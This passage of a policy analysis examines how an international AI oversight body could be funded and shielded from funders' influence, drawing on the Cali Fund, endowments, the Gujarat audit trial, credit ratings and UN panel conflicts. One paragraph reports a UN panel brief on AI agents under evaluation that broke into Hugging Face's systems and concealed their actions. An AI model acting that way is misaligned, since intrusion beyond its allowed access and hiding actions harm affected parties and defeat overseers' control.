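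The Cali Fund has almost none of these advantages. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on it in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024 and launched it in February 2025. It covers the use of genetic sequences, the digital records of DNA that companies use to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. Large companies in those industries should pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue, and at least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. For a company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $1 billion, the contribution would be $10 million under either formula.

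Supporters hoped the fund might eventually raise more than $1 billion a year. It received its first payment, $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI, in November 2025.

Companies have little to gain by paying. Anyone can download genetic sequences from public databases without signing a contract, and it is hard to prove which sequences went into a product. A company that contributes gets the same data as a rival that doesn't. Paying also may not protect it from separate charges under national laws on genetic resources, so cautious lawyers have a reason to advise waiting. Governments could change this by making payment compulsory, but the fund would then depend on a levy.

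Manufacturers of flu products pay WHO more willingly than companies pay the Cali Fund because WHO's network supplies something they need and can't get elsewhere. The Cali Fund's rate is not obviously the problem, since 0.1 percent of revenue would raise a lot of money if companies paid it as willingly.

An AI body would need an equivalent of the virus samples, something developers would pay to get. Published standards would not work, because any developer could copy them for free, like a genetic sequence. Incident reports could be worth paying for, but withholding them from a developer that hadn't paid might let the same accident happen twice. The best candidate is probably testing that requires secret knowledge. Developers cannot lawfully assemble classified information about nuclear weapons to test what their models can reveal, but governments can let cleared staff run the test. Hassabis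 wants his proposed body to work with the US national laboratories on this kind of testing. An international body could offer it only if several governments trusted that body with their secrets, and they would probably lend it experts long before they gave it documents.

The flu scheme also suggests keeping expectations modest. Its $28 million a year would cover 19 percent of the hypothetical body's budget. The amount stayed the same for more than a decade while inflation reduced its value.

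### Terms that would make a contract hold

A well-written contract can make agreed contributions steadier, although companies can still refuse to sign one. Suppose five developers each promise a hypothetical oversight body $10 million a year, together covering a third of its permanent budget. If any of them can stop at once, an angry company can withdraw $10 million that the body has already committed to spend. If the contract requires three years' notice, the company still owes $30 million after giving notice, and the body has time to find another funder or shrink gradually.

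The contract should also specify who covers a missing share. If one company left and the other four had to make up the full $50 million, each would pay $12.5 million. After a second departure, the remaining three would each pay $16.7 million. Each departure would give the remaining companies a stronger reason to leave. Capping each company's payment and having member states or a reserve cover the gap would be safer.

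A developer founded after the contract was signed would owe nothing. Governments could require companies that supply AI to the public sector to join, which would be easier to enact than a tax but would reach only those companies. The contract would also need to remain binding after a takeover, since the buyer of an AI company might not share its views on oversight.

### Gifts to get started

Philanthropists can act before governments or companies agree. One proposal would have foundations fund an interim international AI institute to begin work while states negotiate a treaty. A few large foundations could afford the $80 million that the hypothetical body needs for its first two years. That early work requires no legal power over developers. The institute could hand its staff and methods to the permanent body once the treaty took effect.

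The risk is that the gift would run out first. Year 3 costs at least $100 million, excluding equipment, and a donor that had planned for two years might have to choose between making a much larger gift and closing a working institute. The donors should set a closing date at the start and hold back enough to pay for an orderly shutdown. They could also release the second year's money only once a certain number of governments had begun to contribute, much as Warren Buffett did with the nuclear fuel bank. Koivula and Tlaie, who would accept philanthropic money in their own fund, describe such support as unpredictable and too small to sustain independent testing.

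Large gifts can also lose value before they arrive. In 1997 Ted Turner promised $1 billion for UN causes over ten years, to be paid from his Time Warner shares. The shares lost most of their value after the company merged with AOL, and he took much longer than ten years to finish paying. A donor whose wealth consists of shares in AI companies could have the same problem. An AI body should count such a gift as income only once it has sold the shares.

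cknoll (2026), in *An IAEA for AI*, asks for a gift on Turner's scale from a frontier developer. The blogger's open letter of 9 June, drafted with Anthropic's own model Claude, urges Anthropic to provide about $1 billion to seed an International AI Verification Agency. The agency would use features built into chips to confirm that a large training run had taken place, without seeing the model or its data. cknoll thinks states will take perhaps a decade to trust a new institution, much longer than engineers will need for the technology, so its founders should create the agency first and have it commission the method.

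That reverses the order of a staged appropriation, in which the method has to work before most of the money arrives. Diplomacy will probably be slower than engineering, as cknoll says, but an agency can start negotiating with a small staff. $80 million would pay for the invented body's first two years, and funders could hold back the other $920 million until there is evidence that the chips' reports are reliable.

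A contribution of $1 billion would be affordable for Anthropic, but it would be more than the rounding error the letter calls it at current market scale. It would be about 1.5 percent of a year's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, or between five and six days' sales.

cknoll proposes two devices to stop Anthropic from dominating the agency. Any company that wanted recognition as a legitimate frontier developer would have to contribute. And Anthropic's money would sit in escrow, an account it could not control alone, until a set number of other contributors joined. The letter leaves that number open, and a great deal depends on it. Take the six companies that signed the White House commitment in September. If Anthropic's gift required all five of the others to pay, Meta alone could block it. If it required only two, Google and OpenAI could release the money, but Meta, Nvidia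 and xAI could wait for them to do so and save the expense.

Escrow protects the first donor from paying alone, but it gives the last one little reason to pay. Recognition as a frontier developer might provide a reason, but a company with a billion users does not need a certificate to prove that it is at the frontier. Recognition would have to bring something else the company wanted, such as government contracts or cheaper insurance.

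### The arithmetic of an endowment

Spending a $1 billion gift directly would keep the body going for several years. Investing it and spending only a small part each year could keep a much smaller body going indefinitely. The capital needed is:

capital = yearly spending ÷ spending rate

| Share spent each year | Income from $1 billion | Capital needed for $150 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 million | $5 billion |
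| 4% | $40 million | $3.75 billion |
| 5% | $50 million | $3 billion |

At 4 percent, cknoll's $1 billion would produce $40 million a year. That would cover the invented body's first phase but only 27 percent of its permanent budget. Funding the full permanent budget would take $3.75 billion, seven times the total start-up cost of $530 million.

The 4 percent rate assumes good investment returns. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the fund must earn a little over 7 percent to pay out 4 percent and keep its purchasing power. If it earned 5 percent, it would still grow slowly in dollars, but after 20 years its annual payout would buy about 35 percent less. A cautious board might therefore spend 3 percent and need an endowment of $5 billion.

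An endowment raised early can grow before the body needs to draw on it. If public money paid for years 1 to 5, a $1 billion gift invested at 7 percent would grow to about $1.4 billion over that period. It could then provide $56 million in year 6, just under a third of the body's budget after accounting for inflation.

A market fall could also cut the body's income at a bad time. If a $3.75 billion fund lost 30 percent of its value, a payout of 4 percent would fall from $150 million to $105 million. Most endowments soften such drops by basing their spending on an average of recent values. If prices did not recover, a fund using a three-year average would pay out $135 million in the first year after the fall, $120 million in the second and $105 million in the third, giving the body two years to adjust.

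AI companies make up a large part of American share indexes, so an endowment held in an ordinary index fund would lose value in an AI slump, when companies would also be trying to escape their contributions. An AI inspectorate should therefore avoid those shares for financial reasons, regardless of any conflict of interest. Excluding them would make the fund less diversified and cost it some of the gains if AI continued to boom.

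Some donors could afford to endow the inspectorate. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. An endowment of $3.75 billion would take 15 percent of that. But the foundation's wealth comes mainly from its stake in OpenAI, so the inspectorate's largest donor would own part of a company under inspection.

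### The Crop Trust

The Crop Trust shows how long it can take to build an endowment, even for an uncontroversial cause. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and a group of agricultural research centres founded it in 2004 to pay for seed banks, which preserve varieties of wheat, rice and other crops that breeders may need later. It also helps fund the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a backup store for seeds in the Norwegian Arctic.

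The trust set a target of $850 million, which would provide $34 million a year at a spending rate of 4 percent. By the early 2020s it had about $300 million, enough for about $12 million a year. Governments, including those of the United States, Norway and Germany, provided most of the capital. The endowment therefore still depended on government appropriations, but a government that has paid into it doesn't have to vote the same money again every year.

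Even an incomplete endowment can fund some work permanently. In 2018 the trust agreed to pay the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines $1.4 million a year indefinitely for the essential operations of its seed bank, the largest rice collection in the world. At 4 percent a year, that commitment requires $35 million of capital. The institute still needs other money for its research, but it can keep the seeds alive through a bad year for donations.

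Seed banks are unusually well suited to endowment funding. Their costs are low and predictable, and even a short gap in funding can destroy seeds that cannot be replaced. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have a large payroll and need to keep buying new computing equipment. Its $3.75 billion endowment would be more than 12 times what the Crop Trust raised in nearly two decades.

The hypothetical body could copy the rice agreement on a larger scale and endow only the work that must never stop. A small team to receive incident reports, keep records and guard any model weights might cost $20 million a year, which would require an endowment of $500 million. If all other funding ended, the team could keep the facility secure while member states looked for new money, but it could carry out few inspections.

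Donors who think the greatest danger from AI will come in the next ten years may prefer that the body spend the capital. If $1 billion earned 4 percent a year after inflation, the body could withdraw $150 million a year at today's prices for almost eight years. An endowment of the same size would give it only $40 million a year over that period, while nearly all of the donors' money stayed invested.

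## Keeping those who pay from steering the findings

An endowment frees an oversight body from its donors once the body has their money. With every other source of income, payers can stop paying, and they may do so if they dislike a finding. Most could get much of what they wanted without asking for a false report, by influencing which models the inspectors test, who does the testing and how bluntly the inspectors report the results.

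### How payers gain influence

States and companies have much the same means of influence. For the hypothetical body, with its $150 million budget, these might look as follows:

| Channel | What a state could do | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to stop paying | Leave dues of up to $33 million unpaid | Withdraw a contribution of $10 million a year |
| Earmarking | Pay only for tests of foreign models | Pay for research on misuse by customers, but not on its own security |
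| A say in the budget | Vote against money for an investigations team | Bargain over fees and deadlines before agreeing to pay |
| Choice of assessor | Refuse inspectors it considers hostile | Hire a testing firm with a name for lenient reports |
| Shared staff | Lend officials who expect to return to their ministry | Lend engineers, or offer jobs to the body's reviewers |

Governments have used these channels against existing organisations. In 2018, Russia and China pressed the UN's budget committee to cut human rights posts in peacekeeping missions, which the committee could do without changing any mission's mandate. IAEA agreements also let governments refuse particular inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, according to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi.

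Companies have no vote on an intergovernmental budget committee, though drug companies have something close to one when they negotiate fees and review deadlines with the FDA. But an AI developer, unlike most governments, controls the model itself, and could withdraw access to it even if it could not withdraw its funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time.

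Influence of this kind is hard to measure because a reviewer who softens a report seldom admits it. Outsiders also usually have no independent measurement to compare with the report, although researchers in India did.

### The Gujarat audit trial

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than it cost to take the samples properly.

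Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year trial covered all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

For the chosen plants, the researchers made four changes:

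- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

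Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reports with actual conditions in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit in the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

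False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affect the average, and limiting the weight of the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

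The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The bonuses may have mattered, since reported pollution at those plants jumped when accuracy began to affect pay. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor, and without repeat checks, it could bribe the one it was assigned.

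### From factories to AI models

Gujarat already had auditor rotation, required qualifications and the threat of losing a licence, but these ordinary professional safeguards failed until the auditors' incentives were changed. This is the most useful finding for an AI body, because many proposals for AI auditing rely on similar rules while letting the developer choose and pay the auditor.

The evidence for a pooled fund on its own is weaker. The researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool, so the trial did not test a pool funded by the audited companies, like Koivula and Tlaie's assessment fund. A few large developers could still threaten to leave such a fund together.

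Repeat checks would also be harder to do for AI. Two competent laboratories that sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers. But Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science" of assessing frontier models, so two honest teams might disagree about whether a model is deceptive. If their pay depended on agreement, both would have a reason to run the most conventional tests and ignore anything odd. The body could reduce this problem by planting a known flaw in a test model and rewarding assessors who find it.

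Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. The researchers think plants cut their pollution because honest reports exposed them to such penalties. An AI body with no power to penalise anyone might get more accurate reports without changing developers' behaviour.

Copying the trial would add a modest cost. The new audits cost 88 percent more than the old ones, not counting the repeat checks, but the old price was low partly because auditors skipped the work. If the hypothetical body repeated a fifth of its 25 yearly reviews at a direct cost of $400,000 each, it would spend $2 million a year, or 1.3 percent of its budget.

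### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The large agencies earn most of their fees from the companies and governments that issue the bonds, so an agency that gives low ratings may lose customers. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

Some of the best evidence comes from the 1970s, when the rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's switched in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 article in the Journal of Financial Economics. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings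 rose and the gap disappeared.

Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies, both from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds. The staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the staff closer to the business side, and the size of their disagreement helped predict later downgrades.

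None of these studies was an experiment, and agencies' ratings can differ for innocent reasons such as method. But a difference in method does not easily explain why ratings rose when an agency started charging issuers, or why the gap grew with the money at stake. Together, the studies make it quite likely that agencies inflated ratings, though not by enough to explain the 2008 financial crisis alone. A US government commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies had also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake they could have made whoever was paying.

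One inexpensive remedy is for an AI body to require the full fee before a review begins, as the FDA does with drug applications. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an issuer could not refuse to pay after seeing a disappointing rating. Upfront payment would protect the fee for the current review, but an assessor hoping to be hired for the next one would still have a reason to soften its findings.

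### The case for and against self-regulation

The members of a self-regulator such as FINRA provide its income and some of its governors, which gives the industry influence over the whole organisation as well as individual reports. Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial crises in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank. He accepts that self-regulators could have a narrow role in AI but argues that they can't replace public oversight. He worries that governments will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, also written for the institute, objects that AI companies warn about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to take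 part in oversight.

Funding from developers could worsen the problem Steele worries about. If three large developers paid most of a self-regulator's costs, they could push for tests that cost $20 million to prepare for, more than a start-up could afford. The rules might look strict while protecting the companies that wrote them from smaller competitors.

Defenders reply that an industry body can solve a problem that individual companies cannot. A developer that spends longer on safety may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to slow down. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that financial regulators have spent nearly a century refining a suitable model, in which private bodies govern their members under federal supervision. In a paper introduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on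 Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas adds that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging whether developers' precautions are adequate.

Companies have an even stronger reason to watch one another when a disaster at one would hurt them all. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law article written after the 2008 crisis, argues on this basis that the financial industry should be directly responsible for preventing systemic crises. Nuclear power is the more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund and which inspects their plants. A good rating can lower a plant's insurance costs, and a government regulator can step in if the institute's pressure fails. AI companies may also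 be vulnerable to one another's disasters, but they compete much harder than electricity utilities do.

Government supervision makes this reply stronger, but it brings another payer's politics into the organisation. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the SEC gradually took authority from financial self-regulators by reviewing their decisions and applying informal pressure. The institute thinks some of this was justified, because the private bodies can fine members or exclude them from the market. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that every US federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. An AI self-regulator under federal supervision would therefore be exposed to the politics of whoever was president.

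Gadinis prefers the design of the board that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession ran the board as a club from 1973 until 2001, when reformers separated it from the industry that paid for it. Members had to work full-time, give up their ties to accounting firms and draw their salaries from a foundation they did not control. From 2009, a group of public regulators could veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

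Even this design did not keep politics out. In October 2008 the board relaxed a rule on how banks valued some of their assets, skipping its usual consultation, because the European Union was threatening to change the rule on its own. The EU could put pressure on the board without touching its salaries, because it could stop using part of the board's work. An AI body would face the same threat from any large market that adopted its standards.

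The two camps agree on more than their headlines suggest, since Steele allows self-regulators a limited role and the Lawfare article calls for public supervision. Companies are well placed to build testing tools and share information about incidents, but the evidence from auditors and rating agencies is a good reason not to let companies choose or pay the people who decide whether a model has passed.

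### Pooled money and random assignment

A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose prevents earmarking and keeps assessors from depending on a particular company for a fee. But some donors will give less because they can't show voters or shareholders what they paid for, though the World Bank study suggests that unrestricted money may achieve more.

Random assignment prevents a company from picking its assessor, but few teams are qualified. If only three organisations can lawfully test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, each will conduct about a third of a developer's reviews and get to know the company well. Random assignment may also miss the best team for a model, so the body could keep separate lists for biology, cybersecurity and other specialities, and draw from the relevant one.

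A developer should be able to object to an assessor who has worked for a competitor, but only if it publishes its reasons. Otherwise it could keep rejecting assessors until it got the one it wanted, as states can with nuclear inspectors.

### Limits on each donor

A cap on any payer's share weakens the threat to stop paying. If the hypothetical body capped every member at 10 percent, the most it could lose if one state stopped paying would fall from $33 million to $15 million. But the cap would also cut what the United States and China together owed under the UN scale from $63 million to $30 million, and the other members would have to pay $120 million instead of $87 million, 38 percent more. A strict cap is easier to justify for voluntary gifts than for dues, because states have at least agreed to the dues in a treaty.

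The body would also have to count related donors together. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, for example, so separate 10 percent caps on the three companies could let companies with overlapping interests provide 30 percent of the money.

Curl recommends that an AI organisation adopt the rules for earmarked gifts proposed by Kristina Daugirdas, a law professor at the University of Michigan. She would require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share of a programme's budget from any one donor, and define in advance which restrictions donors may set. For example, a donor could restrict its gift to vaccines, but not to coronavirus vaccines made in its own country.

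The first two rules work only together. Suppose the body wants $3 million to study how well models resist being misused in cyberattacks. If the only rule were a minimum of three donors, one company could give $2.98 million and two friendly organisations $10,000 each. A 40 percent cap would limit the largest gift to $1.2 million. The rules may delay useful projects until a second or third donor is found. They also wouldn't stop donors with the same interest, such as five developers, from jointly funding research that suits them all.

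Under the third rule, the AI body could accept money "for testing models' knowledge of biology" but refuse money from a company that sells closed models "for testing open models' knowledge of biology". It should publish the list of permitted restrictions before it asks for gifts, because staff who have to decide case by case will find it hard to turn down $5 million.

### Long commitments and access to models

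Multi-year commitments weaken a funder's threat to stop paying, at least until renewal approaches. If five developers each paying $10 million a year signed five-year contracts on the same day, all $50 million in yearly funding would come up for renewal together, and the body might be more cautious in its year 5 findings. If one contract ended each year, only $10 million of that would be up for renewal at a time. Long commitments also give payers less flexibility and expose the body to inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, a fixed contribution of $10 million would buy about 11 percent less in its fifth year than in its first.

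Nguyen and colleagues would put money and access to models in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Other funding rules leave companies that power. The agreement would cover several years and include models that developers use internally but haven't released. It would work best if it set a deadline for providing a model and a penalty for missing it, perhaps six months' extra contributions. Companies would demand stricter security in return, and some might refuse to sign.

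The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access, independence and transparency in its first standard, AEF-1. Common conditions help evaluators resist a company that offers money on weaker terms. But a tester that insists on them can still lose the contract to one that doesn't, so the oversight body should write them into every contract it awards or recognises.

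### Separating the budget from the payers

People who don't fund the body can decide how it spends its money. The founders could appoint a small budget board of, say, former auditors and scientists, who could not work for a member government or an AI company during their term or for three years afterwards. A funder angry about an investigation would then be unable to use the next budget meeting to abolish the team responsible.

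Payers will object, with some justification, if people who pay nothing set the budget. Member states could approve a five-year total, $750 million before inflation for the hypothetical body, and let the board divide it between testing, inspection and other work. The states could still shrink the body at the next vote, but they would have to cut the whole organisation rather than one inconvenient department. Large payers will try to influence board appointments instead, but fixed, staggered terms would slow them down.

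Nguyen and colleagues would also separate funding by type of work. They would use only neutral, non-industry money to fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. If writing standards cost the hypothetical body $10 million a year, members' dues could easily cover it, so the body would lose little income under this rule.

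Companies should not fund the writing of standards they have to meet, but this rule doesn't remove all their influence. If companies funded a set of testing tools that measured cyber skills well and deception badly, the tools would influence what evaluators examined, even if no company had helped write the standard. Public bodies therefore also need a say in which tools get built, although government money isn't neutral either when the government wants its own companies to do well.

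FINRA gives public governors more seats than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that "composition drift" remains a worry, in which public members' interests change over time and the board's priorities change with them. A governor can join as an independent academic and later take consulting work from an AI company. Limits on donations would not prevent that, as a UN dispute showed in September 2026.

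### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on a serious incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

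According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings, which protects the panel from its host. The UN learns about members' outside ties through disclosure, but disclosure doesn't remove them. In July, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel's first report for including no declarations of individual members' interests.

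A conflict of interest does not prove bias, and the direction of a finding can't show whether money influenced it. The brief was severe about an incident at OpenAI, so the company's backers are unlikely to have softened it, but an investor in a competitor might welcome a severe report.

Some panel members' ties are easy to see. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies Joelle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a scientist at Microsoft. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. The day after the brief came out, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Readers can weigh that remark because they know her employer, but they would find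 it harder to judge a member whose university laboratory received $2 million a year from a foundation whose founder owned shares in an AI company.

The foundation's money for the laboratory would never enter the panel's accounts, so the laboratory would still depend on the foundation even if the UN pooled every contribution to the panel, capped each donor at 5 percent and published every amount. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with its reviewers, so it needs rules about people as well as money.

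Existing organisations handle experts' conflicts of interest in different ways. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, WHO discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that examines confidential forms. For the UN's AI panel, they recommend itemised public declarations and a committee that can make members withdraw from particular work. Someone with authority also has to adopt the rules. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN resolution that created the panel left its procedures undefined because governments could not agree, whereas all the IPCC's member states decide its conflict rules together.

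Banning everyone with industry ties would go too far, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or taken its grants. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. A fixed limit is simple to check, but three members would have much more influence in a group of five than in a group of 20, so a percentage would be safer.

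The panel could still write a brief on OpenAI if ten of its 40 members had to withdraw. But an inspectorate might have only five specialists in biological risk, and if three had recently worked for the developer under review, only two could take part. The inspectorate should therefore publish reviewers' jobs, shareholdings and research grants for the past five years, including grants from investors' foundations, and arrange substitutes from other institutes before a review begins.

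## A ten-year budget that moves from start-up money to permanent income

Rules about donors and reviewers work better when no single kind of payer covers the whole budget. From year 6, the hypothetical body could raise half of its $150 million annual budget from assessed contributions (dues), a third from a levy on the AI industry and a sixth from fees for model reviews. The table shows one way to reach this mix, with amounts in millions of dollars at constant prices.

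| Year | Spending | Start-up money | Dues | Levy | Fees | Reserve at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 50 | – | – | 75 |
| 6 to 10, each year | 150 | – | 75 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Ten-year total | 1,280 | 530 | 450 | 250 | 125 | 75 |

Spending in years 3 to 5 includes $50 million a year for equipment. Member states start paying dues in year 4, while start-up money still covers all spending, so the body can save the first two years' dues as a reserve. Starting dues early also gives governments time to fit the payments into their budgets and lets the body learn which members pay late before it depends on their dues.

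### The order of legal steps

The levy sets the timetable because it needs the most legislation. If the body collected the levy a year ahead, as the EU does with its platform fee, companies would have to make the first payment by the end of year 5. The law would have to be in force at the start of that year so that companies knew what to report. Parliaments would therefore have to vote in years 3 and 4 on a text that negotiators had finished in phase 1.

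| Year | Legal step | Money that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiators draft the treaty's funding articles and a model levy law | All permanent income |
| 2 | States sign the treaty | All permanent income |
| 3–4 | Parliaments vote on ratification, the levy and compulsory model reviews; the treaty takes effect early in year 4 | Dues of $25 million in year 4 and $50 million in year 5 |
| 5 | Levy laws take effect; companies report their figures, receive bills and pay | $50 million for year 6 |
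| 6 | Developers must obtain a review before releasing a frontier model | $25 million a year in fees |

The treaty should set the formula for dues and the terms of the levy, and it should require each member to pass the levy law when it ratifies the treaty. Otherwise a government could take its seat, vote on the budget and leave the levy for a later parliament.

Ratification could easily take longer than the table allows. The IAEA's statute took effect nine months after states approved it in October 1956, but the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and didn't take effect until April 1997. At the slower pace, an AI treaty signed at the end of year 2 would take effect early in year 7, and the body would have no dues and no reserve when its start-up money ran out. The states that signed the chemical weapons treaty paid for a preparatory commission until it took effect.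 Signatories of an AI treaty could similarly agree to pay dues from year 4, though each would still need its legislature to grant the money.

A year 3 review of the hypothetical body would show its founders whether the funding plan had fallen behind and leave two years to correct it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year authorisation for an enlarged American testing centre, with an independent assessment after three years. After the five years, the core functions would get permanent authority and the rest would need periodic renewal. The hypothetical body's review should cover how many states have passed levy laws, as well as how well the tests work.

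### How the IFRS Foundation changed its funding

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the board that writes international accounting standards, has twice tried to replace money from its first funders with lasting income. From 2001 its money came mainly from gifts by about 200 accounting firms, companies, central banks and other organisations. In 2006 its trustees decided to replace most of these gifts with national funding systems by 2008. The foundation, then called the IASC Foundation, set out four principles for the new system in its *Annual Report 2007*. The system should draw on many payers, put enough pressure on countries to make free riding very difficult, attach no conditions that threaten the board's independence, and divide the cost among countries mainly by gross domestic product.

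By February 2008 the trustees had commitments for £13 million of the £16 million a year they wanted. Britain and Italy charged companies a levy, and Australia paid through its regulatory authorities. In Germany and the United States, the trustees still had to ask companies one by one.

Several countries missed the deadline. According to the IASC Foundation (2009), France paid nothing in 2008 because its new system took longer to set up than planned, while Spain's levy and Canada's national system were delayed until 2009. The financial crisis also removed three American donors: Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch. Even so, the IASC Foundation's *Annual Report 2008* shows that total revenue, including publication sales, rose from £16.9 million in 2007 to £19.8 million in 2008. The change took about two years for most of the money and three for the slower countries.

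National contributions to the accounting board then fell 38 percent in real terms over five years, the IFRS Foundation (2025) told its advisers in November 2025. Countries had not raised their payments each year in line with prices, and some had stopped paying. Authorities organise funding in fewer than 30 of the more than 140 jurisdictions that use the standards. Some advisers suggested barring countries from using the standards if they don't pay, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Accounting Body Advisers Eye Banning Non-Paying Countries* (2025). An AI body could hardly forbid a country to follow its safety rules, but it could protect its income by indexing dues to inflation.

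The foundation's second attempt began with the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which it created in 2021 to write rules for how companies report climate and other sustainability risks. Funders in Canada, Germany, China and Japan agreed to provide seed money for 2022 to 2026. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), German public authorities would pay up to half of the Frankfurt office's eligible costs, and no more than €2 million a year, if their legislatures approved the money. The agreement was not legally binding and created no duty to provide permanent funding.

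The IFRS Foundation started cutting costs before the seed money ran out. It lost £1.6 million in 2024 and reduced its staff from 369 to 321 during 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The reorganisation cost £1.6 million that year. About £8.1 million of the seed money, equal to a fifth of the ISSB's 2025 income, was due to end in 2026. Licences and other sales brought in a further 38 percent of that income, so the board would have survived without the seed money, but on a smaller scale.

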